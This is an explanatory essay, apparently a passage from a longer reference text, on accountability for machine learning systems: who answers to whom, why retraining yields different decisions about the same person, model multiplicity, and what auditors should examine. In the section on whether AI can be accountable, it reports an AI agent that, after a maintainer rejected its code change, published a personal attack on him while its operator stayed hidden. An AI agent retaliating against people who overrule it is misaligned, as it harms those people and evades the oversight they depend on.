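# Accountability for machine learning systems: what must answer, who can audit it and how claims are checked

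## What it means for a machine learning system to be accountable

In machine learning, a computer works out the rule for a decision from past examples, whereas in older software a programmer had to write the rule. Banks use machine learning to score borrowers, hospitals to read scans and employers to sort job applications. Accountability is an older idea from law and public administration. It means that a person or organisation has to explain and justify its conduct to somebody who can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. This is hard to apply to machine learning because much of the conduct in question is the output of a program that follows a rule no programmer wrote, and few people can read that rule.

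### An employer and its screening model

A hypothetical employer gets 5,000 applications a year for its call centres and has two recruiters to read them. It buys a screening model from a vendor. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score 0.6 or more get an interview, and the rest get a rejection e-mail.

The vendor's data were records of people whom earlier clients had hired, each noting whether the person was still in the job after a year. Somebody chose to define a "good employee" this way, and others might have chosen differently. The vendor's engineers wrote training code, a program that reads the records and adjusts a large set of numbers until the scores fit the known outcomes. One execution of that program is a training run, and the numbers left at the end are the weights. The weights determine the model, the function that turns any application into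 a score. Developers usually train many times with different settings, compare the results on a measure such as average accuracy, and keep the model that does best, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. The training pipeline is the whole process, from collecting the data to choosing the final model.

A model does nothing until someone puts it to use. The employer set the threshold of 0.6. Serving software reads each CV, converts it into the model's inputs, obtains the score, applies the threshold and sends the e-mail. The model, threshold, serving software and hardware together form the deployed system. Any part of it can cause an applicant to be rejected, so an investigator would need to know much more than that "the algorithm rejected her". If the recruiters raise the threshold to 0.7 in a busy month, people who would have passed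 the month before now fail, even though the model's weights are the same. If the CV reader drops foreign qualifications because it can't process their format, the model never receives them.

### Bovens's definition, applied to the employer

Most of this research starts from a definition developed to study the European Union. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted a way to establish whether European officials and agencies answered to anyone, but found the word "accountability" too vague and wrote that it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *LAAF* (2026), Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of applications built on large language models, the technology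 behind chatbots. They found this view dominant among the studies that define accountability at all, though they did not count definitions.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the elements apply to a private employer with little adjustment. The actor could be the employer, which rejected the applicant, or the vendor, which made the model. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide who answers within either company. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, as courts often do, because this spares them from working out who did what. It can hold the person at the top to account, so that the head of recruitment answers for everyone below. It can hold any member of the group to account, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern moral ideas except in small bodies such as a cabinet. Or it can hold each person to account for what they contributed, which is the fairest basis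 for punishment but needs the most evidence.

The forum could be an employment regulator, an auditor, a professional body, a trade union or a court that hears a discrimination claim. The employer is also a forum for the vendor, since it can demand explanations under their contract and stop paying. Each forum wants different information and judges by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

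Those criteria are only implicit in his definition. Chaturvedi and colleagues make standards a separate element, which seems right for hiring because the same figures can satisfy one standard and fail another. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes the American four-fifths rule, under which a hiring procedure does harm if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women pass the employer's screen. The rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, so the employer fails the test. A finance director who asks only whether new hires stay for a year might be satisfied with the same model.

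The employer needs records to explain itself. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, such as a log of every applicant's score, from records about it, such as the vendor's test reports or the minutes of the meeting that settled the threshold. A company that buys its model may have the log but almost no records of how the vendor built the model. Kun describes such a gap in Houston, where the school district evaluated teachers with proprietary software that linked them to their pupils' test results, and used the evaluations to decide on dismissals and pay rises. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the evaluations. About a decade passed before the teachers won in court and the district stopped using the software.

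Bovens argues that accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. Without that possibility, in his view, one is merely supplying information. Some theorists require only reporting and debate. For Bovens, consequences include fines, forced resignations, vetoes and the bad publicity of having to explain oneself on television. The forum may also leave enforcement to others, as with an ombudsman who can expose a failing but has no power to correct it. A regulator might fine the employer, a court might order it to reconsider rejected applications, and the employer might drop the vendor. Researchers have neglected this part of accountability. Of the five dimensions that Chaturvedi and colleagues looked for in their 122 studies, enforcement and redress came up least often.

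### Transparency, explanation, responsibility and liability

People use all four of these words as if they meant accountability, and each of the four can exist without it.

Transparency is the concept most easily mistaken for accountability. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) points out that the operator of a computerised lottery can run the draw millions of times in private and pick the result in which a preferred entrant wins. Outsiders cannot tell, because one random result looks as good as another. They may know the lottery's rules, but that does not give them the power to examine the draw. Bovens has the same reservation about open government, which gives forums information but does not oblige any of them to look at it. The employer could likewise publish the vendor's test reports on its website without having to answer anyone's questions about them.

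A system can also give an explanation that nobody answers for. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), which discusses loans among other things, notes that a computer can process only the data it is equipped to receive, so its decision cannot take account of new information of a different sort. The same applies to jobs. Suppose that the employer's system tells a rejected applicant that a two-year gap in her work history lowered her score. The explanation may be correct, but she spent those years nursing a parent, the form has no field for this, and she cannot reply to the e-mail.

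A person can be responsible, in the sense of having a duty, without being answerable to a forum. Kroll gives the example of a judge, who has a duty to instruct the jury before it deliberates. That duty alone does not make the judge answerable to anyone, but a higher court's power to review the instructions does.

Liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the liable party, who must compensate, from the accountable party, who must answer for what happened. Kroll recounts a case with a liable party but no individual or team that answered for the failure, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, software failed to convert a number into a smaller format, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct loss of about $370 million. The European Space Agency was plainly liable for the cost,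 but the inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers. Kroll does not think this was necessarily a bad outcome, since the agency could blame the whole development organisation and change how it worked, although doing so required an owner with both the power and the motive to examine the organisation.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers and what machine learning does to them

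In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. She revisited them about 25 years later in a paper with Cooper and others.

She called the Ariane difficulty "many hands". Companies, teams, interacting programs and hardware all contribute to a system, and the person closest to the accident is often not the one who made the decision behind it. Machine learning involves even more people, because each stage of the training pipeline has its own staff and companies often build on models that many people at other companies trained. The vendor's CV reader may be built on a general-purpose language model from a third company. If the CV reader misreads the CVs of one group, the third company can say that it never meant the model for hiring, and the vendor can say that nobody told it so. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such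 harms as a technical problem that engineers can solve, which is probably true where the companies involved keep records and share them.

The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of dismissing errors as inevitable. In 1996 this was often an obvious excuse. It has become more plausible because error is part of how machine learning works, and experts are suspicious of a model that makes no errors on its test data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can attribute each missed tumour to the expected 6% of errors. If accuracy drops after release, they can call the drop a bug, even though the cause may be poor testing or a change in the patients.

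Blaming the computer can obscure the people responsible for a harm. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Developers make this mistake easier when they describe their systems as intelligent. Mathematical guarantees do too, because a company can treat an error rate of 6%, say, as a property of the machine, when people decided that rate was good enough for release. Vendors may also blame a strange rejection on chance, because shuffling the order of the training examples can produce a model that behaves differently, but somebody still chose which training run to keep.

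The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the licence. Cooper and colleagues find that vendors of machine learning systems now refuse independent auditors on grounds of trade secrecy, and that makers of products such as self-driving cars shift blame to the human user. The employer's contract might well state that scores are advisory and that the recruiters make every decision, even though two recruiters cannot read 5,000 applications.

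Cooper and colleagues propose audits at each stage of the pipeline, clearer standards of care, and strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it whether or not anyone proves fault. They also offer some evidence that the barriers can be lowered. Computer scientists came to expect one another to correct discriminatory outputs, though they could have dismissed them as bugs or as inherent in the method. This expectation among researchers still falls some way short of a company answering to a forum.

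Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think it too hopeful to treat the barriers to accountability as removable. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort". The phrase overstates their thesis, since they mean effort within an existing arrangement and accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again. Their better point is that some companies profit from these conditions and don't want to remove them. Several of the 20 conditions concern attempts to hold the AI system itself to account.

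### Can the AI system be the one that answers?

Kun writes as though a machine learning system could itself be accountable. He often describes an AI as the agent that grants the loan, steers the car or draws up the shifts. The trouble with today's AI, he writes, is that people cannot question it, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. He compares its users to the English barons of 1215, who faced a powerful king with no duty to explain himself and won a charter that allowed 25 of them to call him to account, by force if necessary. Nguyen and colleagues cite proposals by Banteka and by Turner that go further and would place legal liability directly on AI systems.

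The most persuasive argument on this side is Kun's view that accountability exists to steer future behaviour, and that reward and punishment are only tools for doing so. Developers can change an AI system's behaviour by updating it. If the new version stops causing the harm, accountability has achieved its purpose, whether or not the system felt remorse.

Kroll distinguishes the object of record-keeping from the subject of accountability. Investigators keep records on machines and software, but whoever answers for them must be a moral agent, someone who could have acted otherwise and whom others can praise or blame. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from developers, owners and operators. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody can sue, imprison or fine an AI system, and that it cannot recognise a sanction as one and learn from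 it. One of their interviewees compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

Courts hold companies to account even though companies have no feelings. Kroll accepts companies as "constructed persons", so the lack of an inner life cannot be the whole objection to holding a machine learning system accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* records continuing disagreement among philosophers over whether only humans bear moral responsibility.

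For present systems, the party that can be held accountable in practice seems to be the company, not the model. A fine works on a company because the company has money to lose and managers who can change course. If a regulator orders the vendor to delete the screening model, the loss falls on the vendor. If the model improves, the vendor's engineers improved it. Naming the model as the actor adds no consequence and makes it easier for the vendor to avoid blame. Kun's own examples fit this reading. In the case he presents as accountability done well, outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates with models trained for each client. The company's staff answered the questions, the sanction was publication of the results, and the company had 30 days to fix any fault before the auditors made it public. In Kun's full definition, the forum questions "a responsible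 party" about the AI. Much of the dispute is therefore about wording, although the wording matters to anyone looking for a person to complain to.

A recent incident shows what happens when no such person can be identified. OpenClaw is open-source software for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer turned it down. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a human-seeming identity on several sites, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Being the only visible actor did not make the agent able to answer for what it did. The maintainer had no way to find the operator,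 and a rule requiring every agent to have a traceable owner would have given him one. The practical argument would weaken if a system ever held its own assets and ran without an owner. Nguyen and colleagues observe that being accountable is a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. A legislature could in principle confer it on software, but until one does, the accountable actor is a person or an organisation.

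### The order of steps

Kun sets out accountability as a sequence: someone delegates a task to an AI, a forum requests an explanation, a response and a debate follow, then judgement, sanction and an update to the system. Some of the work comes earlier. In a passage that *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, Olsen lists establishing facts, assigning causality and formulating standards among the tasks involved. For a regulator or a union that takes up the rejected applicant's case, the order is roughly this:

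1. Name the actor and the forum. The employer rejected her, so the inquiry starts there, with the law, contract or policy that obliges it to reply.
2. Decide what is in question: the model, the training code, the data, the whole pipeline, or a threshold that the recruiters set.
3. Write down a claim that evidence could refute, with its standard. "The screen is fair" is no use. "In 2026 women passed at no less than 80% of the rate for men" can turn out false.
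4. Choose an examiner who can afford to report bad news.
5. Obtain the records and the access that the claim calls for, before anyone deletes or overwrites them.
6. Check that the model under examination is the one that scored the applicants.
7. Put the findings to the employer and the vendor, and hear their answer. By Kun's reading even the pymetrics auditors skipped this debate and went from the company's responses to their own judgement.
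8. Judge the conduct against the standard, and impose a consequence or take the findings to a body that can.
9. Confirm that the correction happened, and examine the system again when the vendor retrains the model or the employer moves the threshold.

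## How one training program can produce different decisions about the same person

If the vendor ran its training code again on the same records with the same settings, it would probably get a different model. The new model would be about as accurate as the old one, and most applicants would get the same answer from both. But an applicant who scored 0.62 with the old model might score 0.58 with the new one and be rejected, though nothing about her or the job had changed.

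### Where chance enters training

Suppose the vendor's model is a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI. Training starts with random weights, because units that started out identical would all learn the same thing. The program then takes a small batch of records, compares its scores with the known outcomes, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until it has used all the records, then shuffles them and starts over, often for hundreds of rounds. Each adjustment builds on the previous one, so a different starting point or order leads to different final weights. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Before training, somebody usually splits the records at random into training and test sets, so chance also affects which past employees the model learns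 from.

Developers add most of this randomness on purpose, because it helps a model handle cases that were not in its training data. A program generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. An engineer who wrote down the seed might therefore expect to rebuild the model exactly.

The same training program often gives different results when it is run again. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may combine their results in a different order each time, and computer arithmetic rounds after every addition. In the usual number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the machine adds first. These differences can grow over the millions of small adjustments made during training. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning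 Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) describes another cause. PyTorch, a popular library for training networks, selects the fastest way to carry out the work while the program is running, and it may select a different one the next time. Its "deterministic mode" removes some of these effects but makes training much slower.

In the same paper, a process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if, in addition, one can reason about its outcomes with probability theory. Shuffling the records is stochastic because every order is equally likely. The order in which a processor's units finish is non-deterministic, but nobody can specify the probability of each order, so calculations that rely on probabilities aren't guaranteed to hold. In practice the distinction is less sharp, since researchers who study such effects run the same program many times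 and apply ordinary statistical tests to the results. It is still useful to an auditor because reusing a seed reproduces only the stochastic part of the variation.

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa imagine a lender that trains many models on different samples of its data and uses each one to score the credit of the same two people. Each person gets a range of scores, and the two ranges overlap. Some models distinguish between the two people and others do not. Nobody can say which models are right, because there is no true credit score to compare them with. At the call centre, one applicant's scores might run from 0.52 to 0.64 across retrained models and another's from 0.58 to 0.70, with the threshold of 0.6 inside both ranges. Unlike a credit score, whether an applicant would have stayed for a year is a matter of fact, but the employer never learns the answer for people it rejects.

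### Sixteen identical runs

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how much trained models can vary even when the seed is fixed. They ran 27 published ways of training image classifiers (22 methods for reducing bias and five ordinary baselines) 16 times each, with the same data, settings, seed, starting weights and order of examples. The resulting 432 models took 7,117 hours to train. Any difference among the 16 runs of each method had to come from the way the software carried out the calculations.

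They scored every model on seven measures of bias, and the largest spread between runs was 12.6 percentage points. In that case, a method for classifying photographs of celebrities, the gap between men and women in how often the model gave a positive label was 27.3% in the fairest run and 39.9% in the least fair. A much smaller difference would have had legal weight in another of their experiments, which measured disparate impact. The fairest score on that measure is 0%, and a US legal case had used 20% as the limit, which looks like the four-fifths rule stated as a shortfall. Under that limit, a run that scored 17.9% would have passed and one that scored 20.4% would have failed.

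The 12.6-point difference is the largest across 189 combinations of method and measure, and some runs barely differed. On the same measure, an ordinary model for labelling everyday photographs varied by less than a tenth of a point. All the models classified images, so one that scores job applications could vary more or less. The study provides stronger evidence against reporting only a single run. One bias-reducing method had a lower bias score than its baseline in a comparison of single runs (6.1% against 7.8%), but a higher average score over all 16 runs (8.7% against 7.4%). Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on the fairness of such systems, and only 11 used repeated runs. They suggest that developers could train several times and keep the fairest model, provided they test it properly. A vendor that skipped the further testing might keep a model that had scored well by chance,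 and the model that scored 17.9% could exceed 20% with next year's applicants.

In a later study, *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) varied the seeds to find which source of chance affected group fairness most. They trained small networks on US census records to predict who has a high income. When they changed only the starting weights, the measured fairness between men and women rose and fell in almost the same way in all 50 runs, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they changed only the order of the records, the correlation dropped to 0.04. The last batches before training stops seem to push the measured fairness up or down. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and their predictions flipped late in training at almost twice the rate of any other group.

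Ganesh, Chang and colleagues also deliberately made a model much fairer or much less fair, with little change in its overall accuracy, by arranging the order of the records in one final round of training. A dishonest vendor could do the same, and an auditor who inspected only the data would not detect it, because the records themselves are unchanged.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five standard tasks, such as recognising spoken letters and pictures of clothing, and varied one source of chance at a time. Starting weights, rather than the order of the data, often caused the most disagreement about individual inputs. This need not contradict the census result. If a retrained model accepts ten women it used to reject and rejects ten it used to accept, twenty people get a new answer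 but the gap between women and men stays the same.

### Model multiplicity and self-consistency

Researchers call it model multiplicity when many models are about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) define it with hiring in mind in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*. Two models count as interchangeable if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every measure the developer cares about, which might be accuracy alone or accuracy and fairness together. Interchangeable models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by more than some tolerance on another measure, such as who gets an interview. Chance is one cause, but developers also choose which records to collect, which fields to use and what type of model to train. They sometimes pick a type because a popular library makes it easy to use.

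Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, turned the disagreement into a number for each person, which they call self-consistency. Retrain the model n times, each time on a fresh random sample drawn from the training records. Suppose that a of the n models accept the person and b reject her. Self-consistency is then the probability that two different models, picked at random, give her the same answer:

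self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / (n(n − 1))

The formula comes from counting pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of models, and in ab of them one model accepts her and the other rejects her. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If they split 11 to 9, 99 pairs disagree and her self-consistency is 1 − 99/190, or 0.48. If they split 19 to 1, only 19 pairs disagree and it is 0.90. The lowest possible value with 20 models is 0.47, for an even split, and this minimum approaches 0.5 as the number of models grows. The decision about an applicant at 0.48 is therefore close to a coin toss, if any of the 20 models could equally well have been put into service. Self-consistency does not measure accuracy, because all 20 models can agree about her and be wrong.

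The study applied this to COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers have long used to test predictions of reoffending. Across 101 models, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so an audit of group fairness could have missed this inconsistency.

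One remedy is to let the models vote and make no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency falls below a chosen level, for instance 0.75. At that level, at least 18 of 20 models would have to agree. On an older census dataset, the error rate was close to 40% for the people left out and 8% for everyone else. Someone still has to decide about the people left out, who would be almost half of the total on COMPAS.

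Cooper, Lee and colleagues also report that most gaps between groups on the standard datasets nearly vanish under this treatment, and conclude that much of the unfairness in earlier papers came from looking at too few models. Their gaps for the voting method cover only the people it classified, which makes the method look somewhat better. But on COMPAS, the average gap in false alarms between white and non-white people was only 2.1 points for single models of one common type, before anyone was left out. Their warning about using too few models seems sound and agrees with what Qian and colleagues found.

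Risk assessment can be less arbitrary than in the case of COMPAS. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, software that has informed decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

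Similar accuracy does not guarantee that models will agree about individuals. If 78 models were each wrong about 30% of people, and their mistakes were spread as evenly as possible across the population, their average agreement would be only 57%, according to Singh and Castillo's formula. Many of the mistakes their actual models made were about the same people, and the models disagreed mostly about people near the threshold. One reason may be that every model had to satisfy extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation. Singh and Castillo also trained all their models on the same records, whereas the COMPAS figures come from resampled data, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

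Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo would give the prisoner the lowest risk score that any of them produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Compared with single models from the first stage of their method, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%, which reduces public safety. The equivalent at the call centre would be to interview everyone whom at least one model passes, which would mean a longer week for the two recruiters.

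Prison staff in Catalonia see the score and then decide for themselves, which could reduce the effect of chance or leave it unchanged. Researchers have rarely tested which happens, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions in which reviewers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, picked at random. At the call centre, no one reviews the score before the e-mail is sent.

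### Creel and Hellman on arbitrary decisions

Once the vendor has picked a model, chance plays little further part. Two applicants who submit the same information get the same score, apart from small shifts when different hardware or software changes the arithmetic but not the weights. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines these shifts. In passages that Cooper, Frankle and De Sa quote, the philosophers Creel and Hellman write that an algorithm "will produce the same result when run on the same inputs", and that even one with some randomness remains reproducible at a higher level of abstraction. The problem they see with algorithms is "the systematicity of their arbitrariness" rather than arbitrariness in itself, because it can irrationally shut one person out of a large number of important opportunities.

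Suppose a borderline applicant, whom half of all equally accurate models would accept, applies to ten call centres. If each centre uses its own independently trained model, she can expect five interviews on average, and the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same model, the average is still five, but she will get either ten interviews or none, and the chance of none is 1 in 2.

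This is a practical concern because some vendors serve many large employers. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues note that HireVue, a recruitment company, has served more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies. A vendor can train a separate model for each client, as pymetrics did, but models it trains on the same data may still reject the same people.

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa reply that this account leaves out how the model was chosen. Once chosen, a model treats like inputs alike, but the choice itself depended partly on chance, because running the training program twice on the same inputs can produce two different models. They add that Creel and Hellman's appeal to reproducibility works only for the stochastic part of this variation, since probability theory cannot reliably describe the rest.

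The two positions seem compatible, because they concern different complaints. Creel and Hellman explain what is wrong when the whole sector rejects the same applicant, while the reply is about a single rejection. In that case the employer treated the applicant as it would anyone with the same CV, but she can object that it has no reason to prefer the model that rejected her to an equally good one that would have passed her. Whether this wrongs her is harder to settle. Human recruiters are inconsistent too, and an open lottery among borderline candidates might be quite fair, but an e-mail telling her that she fell short of the standard presents luck as a judgement about her. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa make a similar comparison with the courts, where judges also differ but somebody has to explain the decision and answer questions about it.

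Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues point out that an applicant whose results depend heavily on the choice of model cannot tell which applications are worth her effort, while competitors with steadier results can. They also argue that if this uncertainty fell more heavily on a protected group, it could count as an adverse impact under Canadian anti-discrimination law.

### The cost of retraining

Measuring an applicant's self-consistency requires training other models besides the one that rejected her, and the resources needed depend on the type of model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained several million small models on tables of data in roughly ten hours of computing. The image classifiers that Qian and colleagues studied each took about 16 hours to train. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 for one training run of a language model as good as GPT-3, an OpenAI system from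 2020, so 50 runs would cost more than $22 million. Collecting new data can cost even more, but models trained on the same dataset share whatever was arbitrary about it.

A handful of models is not enough to estimate reliably what share of networks come close to the best accuracy in their pool. When Apicella and colleagues estimated this share, results from 10 networks typically differed from the figure for the full 100 by 14 percentage points, and results from 50 differed by about 3 points.

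A single training run can be enough to estimate how much results vary between runs. A training program can save a copy of the model after every round, and Ganesh, Chang and colleagues found that the fairness scores of copies from one run had nearly the same distribution as the scores of 200 separate runs. Using 50 copies from one run instead of 50 separate runs takes a fiftieth of the computing. They showed this for fairness between groups, in small networks. The method probably works less well for estimating how decisions about individuals differ between runs, because all the copies share one set of starting weights.

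*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes another shortcut, which takes one trained network, makes many variants by randomly removing or disturbing some of its weights, and keeps those whose error stays within the tolerance. This was 20 to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives, which included retraining. Any such sample understates the problem because it leaves out some equally good models, and these may produce different decisions about people for whom every model in the sample gives the same result.

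Cost is probably a weak excuse for the employer's vendor not to retrain its model and compare the results. If the model scores a table of facts about each applicant, the vendor can train a hundred versions in an afternoon. If its CV reader depends on another company's language model, the vendor can retrain its own part but not the language model. An outsider who can only submit applications and see scores can't run these tests, because retraining requires the code and the records, and the shortcuts require the weights or the saved copies. A regulator therefore has to decide early whether it is asking about the model or the process that produced it.

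## Deciding what must answer: the model, the code, the data or the whole pipeline

A regulator investigating the rejected applicant's case could ask about her rejection alone, the model that scored her, the code or data behind that model, the whole training pipeline, the deployed system, or the employer and the vendor themselves. Those two companies must answer in every case, but the regulator's choice determines what they answer for, which records they must produce and which faults an auditor can find.

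Kroll calls the thing being examined the unit of analysis and gives the example of a credit score. One examiner might ask whether the score reflects the borrower's risk of default. Another might ask whether loan officers use it properly and whether applicants can game it, and a third whether lending as a whole shuts out groups that are already badly off. He says engineers tend to look at the software, while policy people look at the company or agency. So two people arguing about whether a system is accountable may be talking about different things.

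### A single rejection

The applicant's own rejection is the natural place to start, because it is the event that harmed her and examining it takes few records: the CV she sent, the inputs the serving software extracted from it, the model version, the score, the threshold and the date. These are enough to establish whether the employer applied its own rule to her. If the CV reader dropped her foreign degree, it will be missing from the inputs, and the employer can add it and score her again.

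One rejection with a score of 0.58 cannot show that women pass at 35% and men at 50%, though. An investigator could resubmit her CV under a man's name. A much higher score would be damaging evidence, but an unchanged score would mean little. Kroll warns that changing only a person's race or gender is unlikely to give a sensible comparison, because both are connected to so much else in a person's life. The CV would still show the two-year gap when she was nursing a parent. If women have more such gaps than men, the model can put them at a disadvantage without using names.

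Cooper, Frankle and De Sa find that legal writing about machine learning concentrates on individual outcomes and error rates, much as courts decide one case at a time. They want lawyers to consider the range of results that the training process could have produced as well. Adding this to the study of single cases, rather than replacing it, seems right, since someone still has to decide each person's application.

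### The model that rejected her

Only one model scored her CV. By choosing that model, the vendor determined the score of every CV the employer would later submit, so evidence about any other model is indirect. For this reason, Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must at least be able to query the trained model. They compare it with the training data, the training procedure and the "skeleton" (the system's structure without its weights), and conclude that only the trained model avoids the problem of multiplicity.

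An auditor who has the model can run thousands of real or invented applications through it and measure pass rates and the effect of a career gap at any threshold. The skeleton is easier to understand but supports fewer conclusions. When X, formerly Twitter, published the skeleton of its recommendation system, the public learned that half of the posts it showed a user came from accounts the user did not follow. A hiring vendor's skeleton would not show who passes, but it might show that the software sorts applicants into job categories and scores each category separately, which would disprove a claim that one model treats everyone alike.

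An auditor cannot infer the vendor's intent from a model's weights, and Cen and Alur note that intent matters in much of US law. A model that penalises career gaps has the same weights whether the vendor never noticed the problem or noticed it and sold the model anyway. The threshold and the CV reader are also outside the model, so the screening process can be flawed even when the model is good.

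### Training code and training data

Legal scholars of the internet adopted the phrase "code is law" to mean that software regulates behaviour much as statutes do. They had hand-written rules in mind. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa argue that the phrase does not fit machine learning, where the same training code can lead to many different rules.

Reading the code shows what goal the developers set for the computer. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, one formula in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Emotional posts spread further as a result, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might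 have made the company justify it. That may be right, but a weight of five looks harmless in the code, and the damage became visible only in data about which posts spread. At the call centre, a reader of the training code would find the line that counts a past employee as a success after one year in the job. She could ask, before anyone had trained a model, whether people on six-month contracts count as failures, but she could not work out from that line which applicants would fail.

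The case for examining the data is that many faults start there. Kroll recounts an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where closer attention helped more of them survive. The records were accurate, and the models had learned the pattern in them correctly. More records from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern, so only people who knew how the hospital worked could spot the error. The vendor's records could mislead in a similar way if one client gave its older recruits easier shifts and they stayed longer as a result.

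Data alone do not show how developers used them. One engineer could build a model that relies on the postcodes in a set of records, while another could delete the postcodes from the same records before training. Cen and Alur therefore think developers can easily get around strict rules about what a training set must look like. They still favour making companies disclose facts about their data, because disclosure encourages more careful collection and cleaning.

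A regulator could demand the code, data, random seeds and settings. If its engineers then rebuilt the vendor's model, or came as close as chance variation between runs allows, that would be good evidence that the vendor made the model as it described. It would not be evidence about any models the vendor made but did not sell.

### The candidates nobody sees

Suppose that none of the vendor's candidate models is fair enough, but each has a 5% chance of passing the fairness test by luck. If the vendor trains 20 candidates, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show the employer, and if it trains 60, the chance is 95%. The real chances would be lower, because candidates tested on the same sample tend to pass or fail together, but they would still rise with every attempt. The regulator's engineers can exactly rebuild the model that passed and still not know whether it was the first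 attempt or the sixtieth.

The search for a model therefore needs its own record. It should list every training run with its date, settings and results, and give the reason for keeping one model and dropping the others. The record will show if a vendor passed over a fairer model, and it can also help an honest vendor show that it looked for one and found none of similar accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues found that some of the choices that shape a model are hardly deliberate, and a reason written at the time is better evidence than one a lawyer reconstructs two years later.

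A dishonest vendor could leave runs off the list. An auditor can check the list against the vendor's use of computing power, because sixty runs use about sixty times as much as one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check in *Frontier AI Auditing* for companies that build the most capable AI. They argue that a company that cannot account for its computing may not understand its own activities or may be misleading its auditors. The check would work less well on a small vendor whose model trains in seconds, because sixty such runs would be hard to detect in a day's computing use.

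An auditor who examines the data, the code, the runs and the reasons for choosing the model is examining the whole pipeline. Only the whole pipeline can show why the applicant was assessed by this model and not another. It can also show whether the process is reliable enough to justify using any model it produces. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa doubt this when identical runs produce models that differ widely in fairness. The pipeline is also what vendors least want to open to auditors. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product.

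### Procedural regularity

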